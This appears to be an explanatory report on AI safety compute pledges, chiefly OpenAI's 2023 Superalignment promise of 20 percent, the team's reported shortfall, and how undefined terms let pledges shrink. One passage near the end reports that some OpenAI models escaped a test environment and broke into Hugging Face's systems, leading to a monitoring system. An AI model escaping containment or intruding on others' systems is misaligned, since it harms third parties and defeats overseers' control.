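# Compute pledges for AI safety: how vague terms allow shortfalls and how GPU use can be verified

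## What computing power is and why its allocation is read as a sign of commitment

A compute pledge is a promise by an AI company to devote a stated share of its computing power to safety research, which is work meant to make AI models less likely to cause harm. "Compute" means the computing power used to build and run AI, nearly all of which comes from specialised chips. The best-known pledge dates from 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, so many treat a promise like this, or a later figure for how the company divided its chips, as a measure of how seriously it takes the dangers of its technology.

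Treating compute allocation as a sign of commitment assumes that a company gives up other uses of its chips when it assigns them to safety. Whether that is true depends on how the company uses its chips day to day.

### What the chips do

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built these chips to draw images, and researchers began training AI systems on them around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, programs that mostly multiply large tables of numbers. GPUs suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job, and people often call them GPUs too. One chip in use for one hour is a GPU-hour. Chips differ widely in speed, so anyone counting carefully first converts the hours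 to a common unit.

Training turns a blank network into a working model. The chips run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and, after each batch, adjust its internal numbers slightly to bring its output closer to the target. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Before a company commits that much hardware to a full run, its researchers try their ideas in experiments, mostly smaller training runs and tests, and more compute lets them try more ideas.

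Inference means running the model after training, as happens every time a chatbot replies. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. But a company with millions of users runs many copies, and its own staff and software agents use the model too.

AI companies use inference for research as well as for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme for reporting how a company uses its chips. The scheme counts training, experiments, generating and filtering data, and any internal inference that helps with these as capabilities research (work that makes models more able). For example, a GPU generating practice problems for the next model is doing both inference and capabilities research. Safety research also combines training and inference. A team might train a model with a deliberate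 flaw and then run it thousands of times to see whether a test catches the flaw.

### One pool of chips

The plainest description of how a company shares out its chips comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Anthropic there calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", in a passage quoted by Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Customers, the company's own staff, its researchers and the teams that build new models all draw on it. Fungible means that one unit can stand in for another, as one banknote can for another. Gan, an economist, writes the consequence as an equation:

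x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute in capabilities research, s the share in safety research and i the share that serves customers. If s goes up by one percentage point, x and i together must go down by one. Gan's illustrative starting point is 50 percent for capabilities, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. In the model's baseline, which covers 18 months of very fast AI progress, moving one point from capabilities to safety delays the end of that period by 0.11 months, or about three days. That number comes from a scenario and nobody has measured it, but it illustrates the tradeoff a company faces, since GPU-hours given to safety mean slower progress or worse service.

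A company could avoid the choice by buying more chips over several years, but mostly not within a quarter. Anthropic reports in the same filing that it secures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the hardware comes into use, and that demand has historically exceeded its capacity.

Computing power is not perfectly interchangeable, which makes it harder to judge a company's commitment to a purpose by the share of computing power it allocates. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This makes its computing power more interchangeable, but the company also warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

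The other qualification is that some of the GPU-hours a safety team uses might otherwise have gone unused. In Dean and Larsen's made-up company, 64 percent of GPU-hours go to capabilities research, 21 percent to customers (including 2 percent whose conversations feed back into training), 4 percent to other research, and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen the use of other models for misuse. The remaining 7 percent is idle because machines are spare, down or not yet switched on. A safety team that may run its jobs only on spare machines takes no computing time from other teams. The company can report those GPU-hours truthfully, but they are much weaker evidence of its priorities than hours for which it turned another team away.

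Real breakdowns are rougher than this. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and that Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. From Anthropic's accounts, Gan calculates that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and internal use as well as research, and all these figures measure dollars, not GPU-hours. Still, on these figures, a company could give safety researchers more chips without first taking them from paying customers.

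### The case for compute as a signal

An action is good evidence of someone's priorities when a person with other priorities would not take it. Allocating compute is fairly good evidence by that standard, partly because compute is scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, but companies still run short. In April 2026, Anthropic's capacity lagged so far behind demand that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, as Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026).

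Compute is also expensive. It is Anthropic's largest operating expense and cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and the company has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion in future spending on compute and infrastructure, Forlini reports. At that quarter's level of spending, a company that gives one percent of its chips to safety researchers gives up about $56 million every three months, not counting what customers might have paid to use the same chips.

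A statement of values, by contrast, can stay the same whether a company gives safety researchers half of its chips or none. On the cover of its share-offering document, Anthropic describes its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting good. That statement has some legal weight because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, but it doesn't show how much computing power safety research receives.

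People can also count chips and measure their speed and memory, and two teams cannot use the same computing power at the same moment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regular reports checked by outside auditors would let a company credibly show what percentage of its compute goes to AI research and development. Without such an audit, outsiders have only the company's own count. Even if the GPU-hours are real, a company can make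 itself look better by relabeling ordinary research as safety research. Compute is therefore harder to fake than a mission statement, but how much harder depends on who checks the way the company labels its research.

Apart from signalling commitment, compute matters for the research itself, because some safety experiments require a lot of chips. To find out whether a new training method makes a large model more honest, researchers have to train a large model with the method and compare it with one trained without it, since results from a small model may not carry over. Sastry and colleagues point out that groups without large-scale compute cannot run some experiments. A safety team inside a rich company is in the same position if the company gives it no chips.

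Outsiders can also judge a company's commitment to safety by its headcount, budget or publications. Headcount is the easiest to obtain, but people vary far more than chips do. Sastry and colleagues note that talent is hard to quantify, and that even citation counts depend on the field and favour older researchers. A company can also enlarge a safety team by changing job titles, or hire excellent people and leave them waiting for GPUs. A safety budget covers salaries, outside grants and chips together, so it may be the better measure for work that needs few machines, but a company can meet a budget target by spending only on salaries and grants. Publications show some finished work, but they arrive late and the company decides which ones appear. A count of them also treats a paper that took three people and a laptop the same as one that took a thousand GPUs for a month. Unlike these measures,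 compute shows whether safety staff had the means to do the part of their work that needs many GPUs.

### The objection that compute is only an input

Using more computing power for safety work does not by itself make anyone safer. Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's example counts its safeguard classifiers, which use 4 percent of its GPU-hours, as safety work. If its engineers find a smaller classifier that catches the same misuse with half the GPU-hours, the safety share drops by two percentage points while the protection stays the same. An outsider who reads the share as a sign of commitment would rate the company lower for good engineering. A company with a target to meet can also raise its share by running wasteful experiments.

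Growth causes a similar problem. In Gan's scenario, a company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety also doubles in absolute terms. If the safety team's compute grew by only half, its share would fall to 3.75 percent even though it had more chips than ever. Whether that is neglect depends on whether the amount of safety work a company needs grows with its capabilities research or stays roughly fixed. People who disagree about that will interpret the same falling percentage in opposite ways.

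Some good safety work needs hardly any chips. Researchers can read transcripts of a model's behaviour, design a test, or find a flaw in an argument that a system is safe. Gan's model assumes that half of what a company learns about safety, at its starting allocation, requires no dedicated compute. This is a modelling choice, but not an absurd one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, instead treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That rule seems sensible for their purpose, which is to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities. It would be a poor rule for judging safety work, because the project that uses the least compute may be the one that finds a flaw.

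Most of this is true, and a high share doesn't prove that the work is any good. But a very low share can show that certain work did not happen, because even a talented team can't compare two training methods on a large model without the chips to do it. Efficiency may explain a low or falling share, and the company can support that explanation by showing that the classifier that uses less compute catches as much as the old one did. If it offers no such evidence, and its safety researchers have experiments ready but can't get the GPUs to run them, neglect becomes the more likely explanation.

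The signal is therefore most useful at the bottom of the scale and hard to interpret in the middle. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure rules out total neglect if the company defined safety work sensibly, but it isn't enough on its own to judge whether 6 percent is adequate.

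### From pledge to results

Much of the confusion about compute pledges comes from conflating pledges, allocations, actual use and results. A pledge is the computing power a company says it will provide. An allocation is what it then sets aside internally, such as a quota of GPUs for a particular team. Actual use is the number of GPU-hours that safety work consumed. Results are what that work produced, such as a flaw found and fixed, or a model that behaves better under pressure.

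Suppose a company runs 100,000 identical GPUs all year, which makes 876 million GPU-hours, and pledges 20 percent of them, or about 175 million, to safety. Managers budget 15,000 chips for the safety team, which is 15 percent of the total, or 131 million GPU-hours. The team keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, perhaps because other teams' urgent jobs push its own aside, or because it has too few engineers to prepare experiments. The logs would show that it used about 79 million GPU-hours over the year, or 9 percent of the total.

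Each of these figures needs different evidence. The pledge's wording is public, but the allocation is recorded in internal planning documents, and actual use in the logs of the system that runs the jobs. The gaps between the figures also have different causes. If the allocation is below the pledge, management decided that, but use may fall below the allocation without anyone deciding it should.

Results are the hardest to assess, and they may not rise in proportion to compute use. In Gan's model, only part of safety learning depends on compute, and that part grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning as a whole by only about a fifth.

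## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent: what was promised and what the safety team received

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023 in a blog post, *Introducing Superalignment*, by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike proposed to solve this problem within four years for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and would jointly lead a new team called Superalignment to work on it. They believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, and they admitted that OpenAI had no way to stop such a system from "going rogue".

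OpenAI's methods at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale it up. Before anyone could trust it, the team would have to find ways to train models on tasks that people can't check, search those models automatically for bad behaviour, and try out its tests on deliberately misaligned models.

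### Two versions of the promise

OpenAI makes the promise twice in the post, in different words. In the summary at the top, OpenAI announces the new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers would take "this effort" to mean the team, since OpenAI announces the team in the same sentence. Further down, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", this time for solving superintelligence alignment. It calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but adds that "we expect many teams to contribute".

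If the promise is the one in the post's summary, the Superalignment team could expect the whole 20 percent. The wording in the body would also let a product team use some of it to adapt an alignment method for a released model, and OpenAI gave no indication in the post of how much would then be left for Sutskever and Leike.

The post is clearer about the purpose of the compute. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on harms such as misuse, disinformation and bias. A reader of the whole post would have concluded that the 20 percent was for controlling future superintelligent systems, whichever team did the work, and that making ChatGPT safer would need other compute. A year later, OpenAI described the purpose much more broadly.

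Neither version includes a yearly minimum, a unit of measurement or anyone responsible for keeping count.

Leike's explanations that month did not settle who would receive the compute. In his launch thread, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Leike wrote that 20 percent of OpenAI's compute to date would go "towards this goal", and he invited people to join and help work out "how to best spend this compute". Three weeks later, in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he gave both versions in one sentence, describing the compute as going "to this effort, or to the effort of" aligning superintelligence. He may have been correcting himself, or he may have seen no difference worth correcting, since he co-led the team and probably expected it to do most of the work.

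### How people understood it in 2023

Most commentators thought the team was getting the chips. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The entrepreneur Shapira also named the team as the recipient in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The host of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, told listeners that OpenAI was giving a fifth of its computational resources to a project Leike would oversee.

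These summaries also leave out the words "secured to date", which limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Without them, the pledge seems to cover a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever run. The South China Morning Post instead changed the time limit, reporting the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought. Thezvi, one of the few to notice the restriction, pointed out that OpenAI's compute was bound to grow, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a shrinking share of the total. He still called the pledge far more than anyone had expected.

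The blog Astral Codex Ten called OpenAI's pledge strong evidence that the company cared about alignment, because it was "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture" (quoted in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*). Leike thought it was the largest investment ever made in alignment, and probably more than humanity had spent on the problem until then. *The New Yorker* later put its potential value at more than a billion dollars.

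The reasoning on Astral Codex Ten is sound if OpenAI hands over the chips. But a company gives up GPU-hours only as it assigns them, while much of a pledge's benefit comes on the day of the announcement. In the blog post announcing the pledge, OpenAI also asked machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply for jobs. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

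### What the team's members told Fortune

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave the first detailed account of what happened next. Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. None agreed to be named, because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had already earned. The fear of losing shares was reasonable, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

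According to these sources, OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. It divided its GPUs among teams in a budget that it revised every quarter, and the Superalignment team had to get its share from that budget like every other team. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team's share never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the total named in the pledge.

Researchers at OpenAI could also request "flex" compute, meaning extra GPUs for projects that came up between budgets. The Superalignment team asked repeatedly, and the company's leaders routinely refused. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's requests for comment. *AGI*, on the German technology site Heise, relays a similar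 TechCrunch report that OpenAI often turned down requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. This lends Kahn's account some support, but both reports may rely on the same sources.

Refusing a request for flex compute can be ordinary management, since every team wants more GPUs than it has. These refusals are harder to defend because the team was, by its members' account, already far below the share the company had advertised. A manager who believed the 20 percent belonged to this team would have had a strong reason to approve the requests.

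One of the sources added that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect the full share every year, a quarter of it each year, or very little until a large final instalment. Only one person told Kahn this, but it fits the blog post, which contains no schedule either. Without a schedule, the team could not have proved at any point that OpenAI was behind.

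In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. A source told Kahn that the team had more ambitious ideas but lacked the compute to pursue them.

### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI fired Altman, with Sutskever, a board member, voting in favor. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work and had no further part in directing the team he nominally led. The sources considered him the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over GPUs.

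Five of the sources said that compute became harder to get after the November board crisis, but another said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the trouble started in November, the team may have lost Sutskever's protection in a power struggle, and OpenAI might have kept its promise in a calmer year. If it started in July, the company promised a fifth of its compute without ever budgeting for it. Both accounts could be true if the team lacked compute from the start and then found it even harder to get. All the sources said the team was never near 20 percent, even while Sutskever was still there, so the board crisis probably made the problem worse without causing it.

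Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. In a thread about his reasons on 17 May, Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", as CNN (2024) reported. This is the most important testimony from a named source. Leike ran the team, helped write the pledge and complained publicly while the equity clause was still in the exit paperwork. However, he gave no percentage, and his words cover only "the past few months".

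By then the team no longer existed. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the remaining members, out of about 25, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. But OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). On that account, the research and the compute for it could continue elsewhere in the company. But an observer could no longer check the pledge against one team's budget, and would have to find out how much superintelligence alignment work every other team was doing.

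Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took the rest of their reply to mean that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories for controlling much more powerful ones. That strategy is defensible, but it is much closer to the "existing work" that the 2023 post had distinguished from the new team's work.

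### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Two months later, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman a letter whose first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it gave to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that it continued to uphold this. He added that the commitment was "always intended" for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", without the 2023 limit to resources already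 secured. Altman also left out this limit when he repeated the commitment on X on 1 August, in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reproduces.

By August 2024 at least five versions of the pledge were in circulation:

| Version | Share | Of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023, summary of the post | 20% | Compute secured to date | Four years, as the goal for solving the problem | "This effort" |
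| OpenAI, July 2023, body of the post | 20% | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the entire company |

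Kwon had some support in the 2023 post for saying that the compute was not for one team alone, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. He had much less support for extending the pledge to AI safety in general, because OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and treated the safety of current models as separate work. Sutskever and Leike also wrote that researchers could study many of the problems on today's models, so OpenAI could arguably count some of its work on current models. But it would have to show which work that was, and Kwon gave the senators no such breakdown. They had asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but in the passage on compute he did not say how much had been used so far or when the rest would follow.

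The words "always intended" are the hardest part of his answer to accept. If OpenAI had meant the compute for the whole company from the beginning, its managers had ten months to tell the Superalignment team. Kahn's sources plainly thought the compute had been promised to the team, and so did most outsiders. If OpenAI saw people misreading the announcement in its favour and enjoyed the goodwill, it had some responsibility to correct them.

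OpenAI can also be defended on the literal wording of the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, and the text sets no minimum for any year before then. OpenAI could therefore have given safety researchers no compute by the date of Kwon's letter without breaking the pledge. Saving most of the compute for the end would not have been absurd either. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated researcher first and then run it at huge scale, so they would have needed the most compute late in the period.

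Still, Kahn's account contains no sign that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. The team also needed compute for its early experiments, which it had to finish before there would be an automated researcher to scale up. Refusing GPUs for those experiments while reserving compute for later would have defeated the purpose of the reserve. The wording of the pledge may well permit what OpenAI did, but OpenAI's conduct is difficult to reconcile with the goal it gave as its reason for making the pledge.

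### The figure of one to two percent

The first published figure for what the team received appeared in April 2026, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman for *The New Yorker*, which Thezvi quotes. Four people who had worked on the team, or closely with it, told the reporters that it had between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so the team's capacity may have been lower than the percentage suggests. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

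This figure is not exactly comparable to the promised 20 percent, although people often compare the two and conclude that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less. The four people described a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by a particular date. OpenAI kept adding chips, and a company can secure capacity that it can't use until later. The figure still agrees with what Kahn heard two years earlier, that the team's budget never approached the promised level.

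Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI's leaders had understood the 20 percent to cover safety work across the company, she could have answered that other teams were already using it. One reported conversation doesn't prove what everyone in management believed, but it suggests that Kwon's explanation came after the shortfall.

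When the article's reporters later asked to interview people at OpenAI working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. A press officer's confusion is poor evidence about GPU budgets. More relevant is Altman's own comment that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If the pledge covers safety efforts across the company, as he wrote in 2024, somebody has to decide whether safety-adjacent projects count towards it.

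### How far the testimony reaches

No one has published the team's budget or usage logs, so the claim that OpenAI fell short rests mostly on anonymous sources. There are decent reasons to believe them. They described the same thing to different reporters two years apart, and Kahn's sources named the executives who refused their requests, which gave OpenAI something specific to deny. The team had only about 25 members near its end, so even a handful of sources could be a large part of it. But the sources had lost an internal fight and had reason to resent the winners, and some of those who talked to *The New Yorker* may have already talked to *Fortune*.

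Members of the Superalignment team would have known how many GPUs they could use and how often their requests were turned down, but not necessarily how much compute other groups at OpenAI used for related work. Their testimony is therefore strong evidence that the team did not receive 20 percent, but weak evidence about how much compute OpenAI used in total for alignment, or for safety more generally. Kwon and Altman made claims only about the company as a whole, so both sides could be telling the truth.

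The 2023 pledge is easy to confuse with a newer 20 percent figure from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest AI work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI introduced the system after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The percentage applies only to the monitored work, so if that work took up 10 of every 100 GPU-hours at OpenAI, monitoring would add only 2 more. Monitoring may prevent real harm, but it is not research into aligning superintelligence, so it would count towards the pledge only in the broad version of 2024.

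To check whether OpenAI has kept its original promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company had secured by 5 July 2023 and how many GPU-hours all its teams have since spent on aligning superintelligence. Neither the blog post nor Kwon's letter contains either number. To check the 2024 version, the outsider would also need OpenAI's list of what it counts as safety.

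## How undefined terms allow a shortfall

The number of GPU-hours a company owes depends on eight terms besides the percentage it pledges. If the company leaves any of them undefined when it makes the pledge, it can later choose the definition that costs it least.

| Term | What it settles | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The total of which the company takes the percentage | The company picks the smallest total that fits the words |
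| Period | The dates between which compute counts | A one-off amount and a continuing share look the same |
| Yearly schedule | How much the company owes by when | The company leaves everything to the end |
| Unit | How the company adds up different chips | An old, slow chip counts as much as a new one |
| Recipient | Who may draw on the compute | No team can claim it, and any team's use can count |
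| Eligible work | Which jobs count as safety | Running costs turn into safety compute |
| Reporting | What the company publishes, and how often | Outsiders can't compare the promise with actual use |
| Remedy | What follows a shortfall | Falling short costs the company nothing |

For a fast-growing company, the base, the period and the schedule matter most. Together they can change the amount of compute owed by a factor of forty.

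### Four readings of one percentage

Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity when it signs a pledge, where a unit is a fixed number of identical chips. Its capacity triples every year, and for simplicity it adds new chips only at the start of a year. Over four years it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 unit-years of compute, where a unit-year is one unit in use for a year. The company has promised 20 percent to safety research "over four years".

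| What the company owes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of signing-day capacity, held for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of one year of signing-day capacity, paid at 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same 20 unit-years, all in the last year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.5% |

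Someone who hears "20 percent" probably imagines the 800. OpenAI's pledge covered only compute "secured to date", which supports only the smaller totals. According to one of Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team never learned which of several similar readings applied.

The gap between 80 and 20 comes from the word "compute", which can mean capacity (a number of chips) or use (chips multiplied by time). If the company reads its pledge as capacity, it gives the safety team 20 units for four years, or 80 unit-years. If it reads the pledge as a quantity of GPU-hours, it owes 20 percent of what its signing-day capacity provides over some period, and it has to choose the period. The table assumes a year, which gives 20 unit-years. Wording like OpenAI's would also allow a month, which would reduce the amount to less than two unit-years.

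The example assumes that computing power triples each year, and real growth has been at least that fast. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates OpenAI's capacity in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* from the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electrical power therefore about tripled each year, and computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative and thinks 2026 will probably bring another fourfold rise at both OpenAI and Anthropic. With fourfold growth, the company in the example would have 8,500 unit-years over the period, and the 80 unit-years would be 0.9 percent of the total instead of 2 percent.

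Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much compute OpenAI's own pledge covered. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same capacity as a given set of chips. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, some 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it had set aside exactly a fifth of the 2023 figure, or 20,000, and kept that amount fixed, the safety share would have been 5 percent at the end of 2024 and just over 1 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, when it was probably running fewer chips than at the end of that year, though it may have secured more than it was running.

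### What a company has "secured"

A company can define "secured" chips as those that are running, those waiting to be installed, or all those its suppliers have agreed to provide. Journalists already disagreed about this part of OpenAI's sentence in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the base as "today's secured computing power", which excludes later purchases, while the *South China Morning Post*'s version could include them.

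Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Because of installation time alone, a base that includes every chip sold would be 25 to 67 percent larger than one that includes only working chips.

The gap widens further if contracted capacity counts. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and this capacity will arrive over several years. Suppose the company in the example has 100 units running on signing day, 25 in boxes and 175 under contract for the next two years. Its base is 100 units if only running units count, 125 if boxed units count too, and 300 if contracted units also count. A fifth of that base, held for four years, is 80, 100 or 240 unit-years.

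The broadest definition of "secured" produces the largest pledge, but it also gives the company an excuse to deliver late. A fifth of 300 units is 60, and the company has only 100 running in the first year. It could hardly give safety researchers more than half its chips, so it would have a good reason to wait until the rest arrived.

Even when compute is running, it can be unclear whether it belongs in a company's total. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch AI thinks that including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent. A company can defensibly include or exclude such chips if it decides before it starts counting.

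### Chips, teams and types of work

A company might own 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are four times as fast. If it gives safety researchers 400 old chips, they get 20 percent of its chips but only 8 percent of its capacity. Members of the Superalignment team made a similar complaint, saying they got the oldest hardware.

Legislators can also leave the unit open. A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest AI developers may use for frontier research and development. It measures compute in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, warn in *Analyzing SB 27* that a developer could choose the counting method and assign its chips so as to make its research share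 look as small as possible. A company with a safety pledge would have an incentive to make its safety share look large, and could use the same freedom to do so.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use to convert one chip into another. No ratio is exactly right for every job, because a chip with twice the rated speed may not run a particular job twice as fast. These errors matter less if the company sets its ratios before the year starts and uses the same ones for the safety hours and the total.

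If a company pledges compute to "safety" in general, no manager can claim a share from the people who allocate GPUs. Naming a team as the recipient fixes this, but the company can then end its obligation by dissolving the team. The pledge therefore needs both a named recipient and a rule for who inherits the compute if the team is dissolved.

If a pledge defines eligible work loosely, a company can fulfil it through monitoring alone, without running any safety experiments. Suppose the company in the example uses a monitoring system like OpenAI's on a tenth of its capacity in year four, with the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported. Monitoring those 270 units would use another 54, nearly three times the 20 unit-years the company owes on the narrowest reading of the pledge.

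Westover and Sheffield assumed that companies would adjust or reframe their work to stay outside the definition of capabilities research, so they wrote one that would sooner include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Applied to a safety pledge, the same caution means that doubtful work doesn't count towards the 20 percent. Some real safety research would then go uncredited. This is unfair to the company but tolerable, because it may still do as much uncredited research as it likes.

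### Why a growing company prefers to pay late

In the example, 20 unit-years is a fifth of the company's computing capacity in its first year but less than one percent in its fourth. If the company postpones the whole amount for three years, it cuts the share of capacity it gives up by a factor of 27 without changing the number it announced.

Waiting may also reduce the bill. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same computing would cost less than half as much after three years. The saving is not guaranteed, since tight supply pushed the price of a GPU-hour up by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Waiting is attractive even if prices don't fall, because by year four the executives who made the promise may have left, the safety team may no longer exist, and the public may have forgotten about the promise.

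If a pledge sets no schedule, outsiders can't prove that the company has broken it until late in the pledge period. In year four the company has 2,700 units, so it could supply 20 unit-years in under three days by giving every chip to safety research. Even someone with full access to its logs therefore couldn't prove a breach until about three days before the deadline. If the company owes 80 unit-years, proof becomes possible 11 days before the deadline. If it owes the full 800, it can do nothing for three years and eight months and still, in principle, deliver. A pledge of GPU-hours would count this last-minute use, even though no researcher could make good use of a whole company's chips for three days.

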